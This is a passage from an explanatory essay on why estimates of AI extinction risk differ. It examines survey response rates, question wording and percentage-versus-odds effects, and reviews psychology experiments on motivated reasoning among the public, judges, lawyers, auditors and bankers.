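| Men are more hopeful than women | 63% and 36% expect a positive effect (Pew Research Center) | The gap is over three times that between sectors |
| Belief in AGI goes with worry about losing control | 5% of believers and 1% of non-believers name it as their top worry (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Technical forecasts may drive risk estimates, and stakes may affect the forecasts |
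| People in similar jobs disagree widely | Standard deviation of 23 points among AI researchers (Grace and colleagues); range of 5% to 95% among safety leaders | Occupation leaves most of the disagreement unexplained |

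## How sampling and question wording change the survey results

Some of the disagreement between surveys comes from who answered and how the questions were worded, and only the rest needs to be explained by motive. Uneven participation could plausibly have moved AI researchers' median risk estimate by a few percentage points. Wording can matter more, and it is enough to explain why one team reported that the median researcher gives extinction a 5% chance while another reported that only 3% of researchers worry most about it.

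### Who answered

Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 people in October 2023. About 1,600 of the addresses failed, and of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to accept or refuse because of their views on extinction. The team also offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, after a paid trial group responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid one. Payment gives people with no interest in the topic a reason to take part, which weakens the link between opinion and participation.

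O'Donovan and colleagues ran their 2024 survey only in English and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 questionnaires they analysed represent about 4% of the people they invited. The percentages below are shares of everyone invited, including people whose addresses did not work.

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
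|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 (14%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Completed | About 2,640 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Katja Grace led the 2023 survey at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the group's *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025), she contrasts her response rate of 15% with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. This overstates the difference, because her figure counts everyone who answered any question and theirs counts only analysed questionnaires. Her response rate is still about twice theirs when both are counted the same way. Their larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for differences in opinion between people who answer and people who don't. Field's much smaller survey had a response rate of 10%.

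Several groups besides industry researchers were less likely to respond to the 2023 survey. Women were about 66% as likely to respond as the average person invited, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Women made up about a tenth of the people invited, so correcting for their lower response rate would change the weight of only a few answers in every hundred. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would, if anything, raise the estimates, since researchers who studied there had a higher median answer on the extinction questions.

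The shortage of highly cited researchers among respondents may reflect how busy they are. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people who reply are more likely to be junior, or keen to have their voices heard.

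### Whether worried researchers answered more often

Demographic comparisons can't settle whether worried researchers were more willing to take part, because nobody knows the opinions of those who did not respond. Grace's main evidence that people with a special interest in the topic did not drive the result is that only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey illustrated that option with "This has been a particular interest of mine".

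Removing the enthusiasts would not change the median chance respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes on the five-outcome question. In the full sample, 58% gave these outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if that 58% included every enthusiast, 53% of the other respondents would still have given at least 5%.

Respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Most had discussed it a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey to promote a cause. Their answers are good evidence that campaigners did not drive the result. They are weaker evidence against a milder bias, since people who find AI vaguely alarming may be more willing to answer questions about its future even if they have not thought about it much.

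Some researchers refused to take part because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully.

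Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. This reply defends the survey's subject but doesn't address the slant Dietterich saw in its questions. His objection about assumptions applies to the five-outcome question but not to the three extinction questions, whose wording doesn't assume that future AI will reach any particular level.

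She gives a better defence in the FAQ. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and even rough guesses from thousands of researchers can refute that. The 5% doesn't have to be accurate or carefully considered for this purpose.

The survey's dropout rate allows an estimate of how much people like Dietterich could have affected the result. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, or about 490 people. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. That is a strong assumption, because these people could see only the first three pages, and extinction did not come up until the third.

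Disapproval of a survey doesn't always keep researchers from taking it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, completed the survey but later regretted it because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Of the people who started the survey, 95% reached the final questions.

### How far the median could move

Answers to the five-outcome question provide most of the distribution needed to work out how the results would be affected if worried researchers were 1.5 or 2 times as likely to respond as everyone else. Of every 100 respondents, about 42 gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, 20 gave 5% to less than 10%, 28 gave 10% to less than 25%, and 10 gave 25% or more.

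We also assume that all 20 people in the second group said exactly 5%, and that of the 42 people below 5%, 14 said 0%, 14 said 1%, 8 said 2% and 6 said 3%. To correct for worried people being twice as likely to answer, we count each of them as half a person. If they were 1.5 times as likely to answer, we count each as two-thirds of a person.

| Who counts as worried | Median as reported | If 1.5 times as likely to answer | If twice as likely to answer |
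|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who gave at least 10% (38 people) | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Anyone who gave at least 5% (58 people) | 5% | 3% | 2% |

For example, if the 38 people who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to answer, they count as 19, which reduces the total from 100 to 81. The middle person is then the 41st, who said 3%. The exact figures of 2% and 3% depend on how the answers below 5% are divided. If more of those people had said 4%, the median would fall less.

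A twofold difference in response rates between people with different opinions about extinction would be large for a survey whose invitation did not mention risk. The average person invited was about 1.6 times as likely to respond as someone in industry, even though a job affects a person's free time and need for $50 much more directly than an opinion about extinction does.

Nonresponse could also have lowered the median. If researchers who gave at least 10% had been half as likely to answer as everyone else, the corrected median would be 10%. But no plausible correction would raise it to 25%, the median that leaders of safety organisations gave in 2026, because researchers who put the risk at 25% or more would have to have been about one-ninth as likely to answer as everyone else.

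### Percentages and odds

Experiments on the public suggest that wording can affect results far more than non-response does. One such experiment is in a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute presented in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. When they asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

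In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

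The lower figure implies that humanity's extinction by 2100 is one-fiftieth as likely as a given person's death by lightning, and it would be a mistake to treat it as what people really believed. Many participants probably had no number in mind beforehand and took their cue from the question. A request for a percentage suggests a whole number between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning and presidents suggests that rare events have odds of one in millions.

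The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Research on risk communication suggests that format alone has some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone trying to express the same level of danger in either format might therefore give a lower probability when answering in odds, but this is unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000.

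*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) uses this result to argue against surveys of experts, citing it as proof that wording can badly bias answers about AI. One of the researchers behind the panel replied that the critic had confused framing in general with the narrower problem of measuring very low probabilities. A researcher who thinks the risk is about a third can easily say so in either format, but one who thinks it is "tiny" has little to guide a choice between 1% and one in a million.

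Grace gives several reasons for doubting that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something far smaller. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they were confusedly trying to express minuscule chances. She knew of only one experiment that had found the effect, and even if it is real, answers given as odds may be no more reliable than percentages. People who have thought hard about AI risk have also probably come across other rare dangers. If such comparisons sharply lowered estimates, these people's estimates should be much lower than others', but they are similar or somewhat higher.

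The first of these reasons is weak, because the college graduates gave the kind of answers she finds hard to imagine, with a median of 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. The last is stronger because it concerns researchers themselves, though people who worry about AI are also more likely to think about it. Researchers' training in probability may also make them less sensitive to the format, but measuring how much would require giving them the same two versions of the question.

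### Wording effects among researchers

AI researchers' answers change with the wording of the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The forecast for tasks also depended on the form of the answer. The even chance was 17 years away when respondents gave a date for a fixed probability, and 34 years away when they gave a probability for a fixed date.

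Risk estimates also changed with the question. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9% on the five-outcome question, compared with 16.2% on the extinction question about future AI with no time limit. The five-outcome question covers a broader category and assumes very powerful AI, so its figure should have been higher, unless respondents thought weaker AI was more dangerous. Respondents probably assigned less probability to the worst outcome because the question named four others.

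The means differ by less than a factor of two, and both questions had a median of 5%. Wording clearly affects researchers' answers, but those answers show no sign of a distortion nearly as large as the one among the college graduates. The larger mean is less robust than the median because it depends heavily on the highest answers.

Differences in wording make it risky to compare estimates from different surveys, such as the 5% from AI researchers and the 25% from safety leaders. Wording is less of a problem when two groups answer the same question, as Field's safety researchers and academics did, because wording that shifts everyone's answer by the same amount doesn't change the gap between the groups.

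### Ranking worries and estimating probabilities

"Only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk" and "the median researcher gives extinction a 5% chance" can both be true, because they answer different questions. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding elections with false information. If 97 of them worry most about elections and 3 about extinction, both statements are true.

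The 3% figure would be the same if the other 97% had thought extinction impossible, so it is compatible with almost any median. Karanam goes too far in suggesting from this result that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat.

The 3% figure also makes concern about existential risk look less common than it is, because respondents had to name one worry and O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk ranked 16th, but its share was close to those of bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%). Few people would conclude from the privacy figure that AI researchers don't care about privacy. Counting worries about alignment and control separately from existential risk lowered its rank further.

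The 2023 survey contains both patterns in one group of researchers. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Respondents to the same survey gave extinction-level outcomes a median probability of at least 5%. The two teams may well have surveyed people with similar views and reported different parts of those views.

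An open question records the worry that comes to mind first, which may depend on recent news, and misses a person's second and third worries. A closed question about extinction requires a number from people who might never have raised the subject. The 2023 extinction questions also covered permanent disempowerment, so, as Grace acknowledges, it is unclear how much of the probability people assigned to literal extinction. The news headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity left out this distinction.

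### What the sponsor and questions reveal

Respondents may also react to what they think a survey is for. Dietterich inferred from the questions that the survey favoured the people he calls "doomers". AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on extinction risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, one of these organisations, funded the 2023 survey.

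These cues can lead respondents to treat a technical question as one about which side they are on. A researcher who dislikes the movement might refuse to take part, or answer 0% to avoid giving it a useful statistic. A sympathiser who is unsure might choose 10% over 5%. Such answers could reflect strategic reporting or identity-protective cognition, and a researcher who had never heard of AI Impacts might not give either answer.

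There is little evidence on whether a sponsor's name changes survey results. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and two institutes known for studying existential risk. The logos made no systematic difference to response rates. Of the affiliations named, Oxford by itself got an especially high response rate, and Oxford with its Future of Humanity Institute got an especially low one. Grace treats this as noise, but it is also what we would expect if the institute's name put people off. She varied other parts of the invitation at the same time, so the trial can't settle the question. It also measured only response rates, not whether the sponsor's name changed people's estimates.

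Only 12 people replied when later asked why they had declined to take part. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. These replies show that some people declined because of their opinions, but they are far too few to estimate how many did.

Respondents could also have noticed O'Donovan and colleagues' outlook. The team works in a university department that studies science and society, began with an interest in democratising AI research, and asked whether people who create AI should be held responsible for its effects. A researcher who expected criticism from social scientists may have deleted the invitation. The team acknowledges that some respondents probably self-selected, but doesn't report comparing respondents with non-respondents.

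Both teams drew conclusions that fit their interests. AI Impacts emphasised how many researchers take extinction seriously, and O'Donovan and colleagues emphasised everyday harms and the need for public dialogue. Grace says of her own funding that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias while introducing bias to please donors. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of deliberate slanting, but it doesn't address how a team's interests may less consciously influence which questions it thinks are worth asking.

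Sponsorship is one of the few survey features that could create a gap between occupations' answers even when everyone reads the same words. A developer may think regulators will use answers about extinction to argue for restrictions, while a safety researcher may think the question is overdue. If the developer then understates the risk and the safety researcher overstates it, the survey will exaggerate the difference between their private estimates.

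## Experiments on motivated reasoning, with the public and with professionals

Experiments can test whether a stake changes a person's judgment, because the experimenter decides who has a reason to prefer each answer. The best-known experiments concern politics, lawsuits, company accounts and coin tosses. They show that wanting a particular answer, or being assigned a role, can shift people's honest judgments, usually by a modest amount. Other teams have mostly failed to confirm a more famous claim, that people who are good with numbers are the most biased.

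### How people come to believe what they want

Psychologists long disagreed about whether wishes affect reasoning at all. As Kunda (1990) recounts in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, early researchers assumed that they do, until critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration had another explanation. For example, a student who has passed every earlier exam might blame a failed one on bad questions to protect her pride, or because her record makes bad questions the likelier cause.

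Kunda replied that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, without noticing that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, may remember past successes more readily than failures. Each step seems defensible, so the reasoner keeps an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda takes from earlier researchers.

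Having to build a case for a belief also limits what people can persuade themselves of. Kunda writes that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that they often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Wishes should therefore influence beliefs most when the evidence is ambiguous.

Extinction risk leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning. There are no past AI catastrophes of that size to count, so an estimate usually rests on a chain of judgments. If the argument for catastrophe has four steps, each of which depends on the one before, a researcher who gives every step a 50% chance arrives at about 6%, and one who gives every step 70% arrives at about 24%. Either probability would be hard to call unreasonable at any single step, but the second researcher's final estimate is about four times the first's.

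Wanting to be accurate may not do much to reduce bias in AI researchers' judgments of catastrophic risk. Kunda reviews studies in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less of several common biases, but she adds that this works only if people have a better method available and know it is better. AI researchers have no agreed method for estimating the chance of extinction, so trying harder may only lead them to build a more elaborate case for the answer they started with.

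In those studies, telling people that they would have to justify themselves reduced bias only if they heard it before they saw the evidence. This suggests that motives affect judgment mainly while people are taking in evidence, and that asking them to be honest afterwards doesn't help.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

AI researchers would be relatively safe from motivated reasoning if it came from carelessness or weak mathematics. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested that explanation on 1,111 American adults. Participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully. Each then saw one of four versions of a table of results from an invented study.

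In two versions, the study compared patients who had used a new skin cream with patients who had not, and the table listed how many in each group got better or worse. In the other two, it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not, and the table listed how many saw crime rise or fall. All four versions used the same numbers. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* reproduces them for the version in which the ban works.

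| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The cities with a ban did better in percentage terms, but this is easy to miss without the last column, which participants did not see. Crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in only 75, and it rose in only 107 cities without a ban. Both comparisons make the ban look harmful, but they ignore how many cities were in each group. Swapping the headings "rose" and "fell" reverses the right answer.

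Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When the table was about skin cream, numeracy helped a lot and politics made no meaningful difference. Among people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% found the right answer in the skin cream version, but only 57% did when the same numbers were about guns.

Politics explained much of the drop. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that people were more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer supported their political views than when it contradicted them. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly.

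The gap was wider in the more numerate group because numeracy helped mainly when the right answer was welcome. In those cases, high-numeracy conservatives were 21 points more likely to answer correctly than low-numeracy conservatives, and the difference among liberals was 32 points. When the right answer was unwelcome, these advantages shrank to 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people did the extra work only when their first impression of the table threatened their side, and otherwise accepted that impression even though it was wrong.

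A similar habit would be easy to miss in a research laboratory, because people who have it can truthfully say they have checked some results thoroughly. An engineer may spend two days looking for a bug in a test after an alarming result, but accept a reassuring result from the same test within minutes. A safety researcher may do the reverse.

Kahan and colleagues think this kind of reasoning serves the individual well. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but an opinion that shocks friends and colleagues can make them trust that person less. Similarly, many AI researchers' personal p(doom) has little effect on the world but may matter a good deal to their relationships with colleagues. This is less true of the few who decide how carefully to test a new model. Kahan and colleagues also stress that very few factual questions become signs of group membership,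 so their result applies to AI risk only to the extent that people treat an estimate as such a sign.

The evidence that numeracy widens the gap was weaker than its reputation. The 20-point difference between 45 and 25 points had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been as low as 4 points.

### What later tests found

The partisan gap has appeared again in several countries, but the extra bias among numerate people mostly has not. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the test after publicly registering their plan for it, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis once they have seen the results. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, and Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*,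 say that the replication did not reproduce the numeracy effect. Both teams share members with the replication team.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) classifies the same replication as mixed. It counts one attempt by other teams that reproduced the numeracy effect, six that failed to and three that had mixed results.

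Strömbäck and colleagues' own experiment had mixed results. They gave 1,211 people in Sweden tables about whether refugees raised crime and whether gender quotas hurt company profits. People who put equality first were 13 points less likely than others to read the quota table correctly when it showed lower profits. People who thought of themselves as Swedes more than as world citizens were 14 points less likely than others to read the refugee table correctly when it showed that crime had fallen. More numerate people showed less bias on refugees but more on quotas. A 45-second time limit did not affect the bias.

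In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues also reproduced the bias among 746 people but did not find that it was stronger among highly numerate people.

Kahan and a co-author had argued that some failures might come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit but didn't represent Americans as a whole. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the country, after one of the original researchers agreed it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, health care and taxation.

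Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, and their advantage was the same whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, politics seemed to matter more for less numerate people. Whether the answer suited their politics made a difference of 19 points among people below the median for numeracy and 2 points among those above it, but this contrast between the groups could be due to chance.

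This is the best single test of the claim, and it gives little support to the idea that brilliant people are especially good at deceiving themselves. Critics in both camps of the AI dispute sometimes suggest this, and so treat an opponent's mathematical skill as a reason for distrust. Mathematical skill isn't a cure either, since across the five topics the numerate participants favored their own side as much as everyone else did.

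Making evidence clearer does seem to help, as Kunda's theory predicts. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) showed British participants a table about whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. In one experiment, participants saw the table first with raw counts and then with percentages added. The figures below are the shares who answered correctly among people with especially high or low scores on a right-wing authoritarianism scale.

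| Score on the scale | Correct answer | Counts only | With percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Extremism rose | 64% | 64% |
| High | Extremism fell | 31% | 62% |
| Low | Extremism rose | 47% | 74% |
| Low | Extremism fell | 66% | 87% |

Among high scorers, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers fell from 33 points to 2, and among low scorers it fell from 19 to 13. These figures come from only 171 people. No group saw the table twice without help, so practice may explain part of the change, but probably not all of it. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants also saw the table twice, with a written explanation of the arithmetic the second time, and the bias shrank only slightly.

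The tables in all these experiments have a correct answer, and the bias is strong because finding that answer takes effort. Some disputes about AI are similar, such as whether one model fails a given safety test more often than another, and a clearer table could help settle them. A clearer table would not settle disputes about the probability of extinction, because nobody can supply the correct percentage.

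### When prior beliefs look like motivation

A reliable partisan gap does not prove that anyone wanted a particular answer, because liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe about guns, for example, as well as in what they hope is true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this objection to two standard designs. In one, participants judge a study whose methods stay the same while its conclusion varies. In the other, the information stays the same while the political party endorsing it varies. Both designs change whether participants like the information, but they also change other things that could affect a sincere judgment, such as how well the information fits what participants already believe.

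Suppose two AI researchers read an outside evaluation of a new model, and neither has anything to gain from the result. Before reading it, one puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 80%, and the other puts it at 20%. They agree that half of all evaluators are careful and half are careless. Careful evaluators give the right verdict 90% of the time, and careless ones 50% of the time.

The evaluators report that the model is dangerous. By the first researcher's estimate, careful evaluators had a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, chance of reporting this, and careless ones had a 50% chance. The probability that these evaluators were careful is therefore 74 ÷ (74 + 50), or about 60%. By the second researcher's estimate, careful evaluators had only a 26% chance of reporting danger, so the same calculation gives 26 ÷ (26 + 50), or about 34%. If the evaluators had reported that the model was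 safe, the two results would have been swapped.

| | Researcher who starts at 80% | Researcher who starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the evaluators were careful, if they report danger | 60% | 34% |
| Chance the evaluators were careful, if they report safety | 34% | 60% |
| Estimate of danger after a report of danger | 90% | 37% |
| Estimate of danger after a report of safety | 63% | 10% |

Each researcher thinks better of the evaluators when their report agrees with what the researcher already believed. Both researchers have followed the rules of probability exactly, though an observer who saw one praise a report and the other criticize it might accuse both of motivated reasoning. Both have also moved in the direction of the evidence, but they remain 53 points apart after a report of danger.

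Finding fault faster with unwelcome arguments is therefore a poor test of motive when people start from different beliefs. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reach a similar conclusion about research on climate opinion. They argue that most of its findings could be explained equally well by people wanting to reach a particular conclusion or by people wanting the truth but trusting different sources. They call this the "observational equivalence problem". They do consider reasoning biased when people rate evidence as weak because it contradicts their existing belief. The calculation suggests that even this sign can mislead, since a reader who is unsure of a source's quality can reasonably judge it partly by what it reports.

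It is less clear how much the objection weakens the table experiments. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that participants had to say what the numbers showed, not what they believed about the world, so letting a prior belief decide the answer was a mistake wherever the belief came from. Still, someone who cannot do the sum may guess that the invented study found what real studies would find. There is a hint of this in the original experiment, where people were on average 26 percentage points more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer was that crime had increased. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many participants of all political views expected a ban to fail.

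Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political identity from that of prior beliefs by measuring what participants already believed about each topic. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the effect of identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Beliefs that the measure missed may explain some of the remaining 8.1 points, but the result suggests that identity has an effect of its own.

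Elections make it easier to separate the effects of wishes and expectations, because many people expect the candidate they dislike to win. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Tappin and colleagues showed polls to supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. According to PsyPost, people changed their forecasts most when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. On both sides, most people who expected their candidate to lose did not give extra weight to polls that confirmed this, so their wishes affected them more than their expectations did.

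Few AI researchers hold a view of catastrophic risk that is uncomfortable for them, in the way that expecting Clinton to win is uncomfortable for a Trump supporter. Examples would be a researcher who owns shares in an AI company and puts the risk at 50%, or a safety researcher who puts it at 1%. Such people would reveal more about motivated reasoning than typical members of either camp, because what they expect differs from what they would like to believe. A simpler way to separate the two is to assign stakes at random, so that the groups start with the same beliefs on average. Researchers have done this mostly with legal and financial roles.

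### Judges, lawyers and law students

Professionals might resist motivated reasoning because their training teaches them to weigh evidence. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true. His later research is more encouraging, at least for lawyers.

In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem asked whether people who left reusable water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. Some participants read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others read that they were for workers building a border fence. The law and the containers were the same in both versions, so participants' sympathies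 should not have affected their answers.

Members of the public answered in line with their cultural values, but the judges and lawyers did not, even though the judges were as divided as the public over questions such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. Law students were only slightly less biased than the public. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that legal training and experience protect people's judgment from this bias, but only on legal questions.

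The study did not assign anyone to a career, so other explanations remain possible. People who let their sympathies sway them may be less likely to become judges, in which case the difference would come from selection rather than training. The judges also knew how a judge should answer a question about a littering law, and may have been more careful than they would be in a long trial with a sympathetic defendant.

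A different experiment found judges less reliable. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant personal details about the defendant. The details strongly affected the decisions and the precedent did not, yet the judges never mentioned the details in their written reasons. The sample was small, the court was unfamiliar to the judges, and the experiment did not test political identity. Still, it shows that experts can give reasons that look sound when something else drives their decision.

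Whether professional training protects AI researchers from motivated reasoning depends largely on whether extinction risk counts as part of their subject. A judge reading a statute uses rules shared by the profession, and a higher court may correct mistakes. Machine learning researchers have similar standards and checks when they compare ways of training a model, but nothing in their own training tells them how to turn such results into a probability of human extinction. When they estimate that probability, they may be closer to a judge talking about climate change than to a judge interpreting a law. Safety researchers have read more about the question, but they have no settled cases to learn from either.

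### Assigned roles in lawsuits and audits

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments that gave students a stake in a dispute by randomly assigning them a side. Pairs of students read the same documents from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair was the plaintiff and the other was the defendant. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a real judge had awarded, and received a small bonus if the prediction was close.

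In an experiment with 94 pairs of students, one student in each pair played the plaintiff in a lawsuit and the other played the defendant. Among pairs who knew their roles while they read the evidence, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $18,500 more than defendants did, in a case where the actual award was a little over $30,000. About 28% of these pairs failed to settle, although failing to settle cost both students money. Honest predictions should not have depended on the role, because both students had the same evidence and the same reason to be accurate.

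Half the pairs learned their roles only after reading. Their predictions differed by about $7,000, and only 6% failed to settle. These students had the same stakes by the time they made their predictions, so stakes alone cannot explain the larger gap among pairs who knew their roles before reading. More likely, a student who already knows she is the plaintiff notices and remembers what helps the plaintiff. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, the effect of accountability depended on timing in the same way.

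The finding suggests that, when interpreting an AI researcher's p(doom), it matters whether they took the job before or after they studied the arguments. Someone who read widely about AI risk as a student and then joined a developer resembles the students who learned their role after reading the case, while someone who first met the arguments in a company's onboarding course or a fellowship at a safety organisation resembles those who read it as plaintiffs or defendants.

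Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of experienced negotiators. They and a colleague asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to list nearby districts comparable with their own. Such lists matter in pay talks. Average salaries were about $700 a year higher in the unions' lists than in the boards' lists. Each side could defend its choices because "comparable" has no exact meaning. This is weaker evidence of sincere bias than the laboratory result, because the negotiators were not randomly assigned their roles and some may have chosen their lists tactically. But it suggests that the pattern also occurs outside the classroom, among people with a lot of practice.

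Auditors are a closer parallel to AI evaluators, because they must be impartial even though a client pays them. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) asked participants to value a fictional company that was for sale. Some acted for the buyer or seller, including as their auditors. Participants gave a public valuation, then a private one that the experimenters rewarded for accuracy.

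The auditors' private valuations still differed between the two sides, although they should have converged if the auditors had only been pleasing their clients. Moore and his co-authors therefore concluded that participants believed their own biased figures. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), an earlier article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, reports from this line of research that private valuations by the sellers' auditors were on average 30% higher than those by the buyers' auditors.

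The participants in that experiment were students. The same article reports a test with 139 working auditors from one of the largest accounting firms, who judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined that they had been hired by an outside party doing business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. Imagining a client shifted the auditors' judgments even though no money changed hands. In real audits, the risk of lawsuits and inspections could reduce the bias, and dependence on fees could increase it.

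The auditors were still biased in their private judgments, so giving the same p(doom) anonymously and in public doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. This applies both to people who work for an AI developer and to people who campaign against one.

### Bankers and their professional identity

Merely reminding people of their role can also influence them. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014). Half answered questions about their work in banking, and the others about unrelated subjects such as leisure. All then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing in advance which outcome could earn them about $20 a toss.

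The experimenters could not tell whether any one person had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half its tosses. Bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6%, while those reminded of their profession reported 58.2%. Similar reminders had no such effect on employees in other industries. Cohn and his co-authors attributed the dishonesty to banking culture rather than the bankers' character, since the same kind of employee was honest when thinking about something else.

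The result did not carry over to other banks. *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo, 2019) describes the same kind of experiment with several hundred bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding them of their profession had no significant effect on the results they reported. The original finding may have been partly due to chance, or bankers in different places may associate different behaviour with their work. Banks that let researchers test the honesty of their staff may also be unusual.

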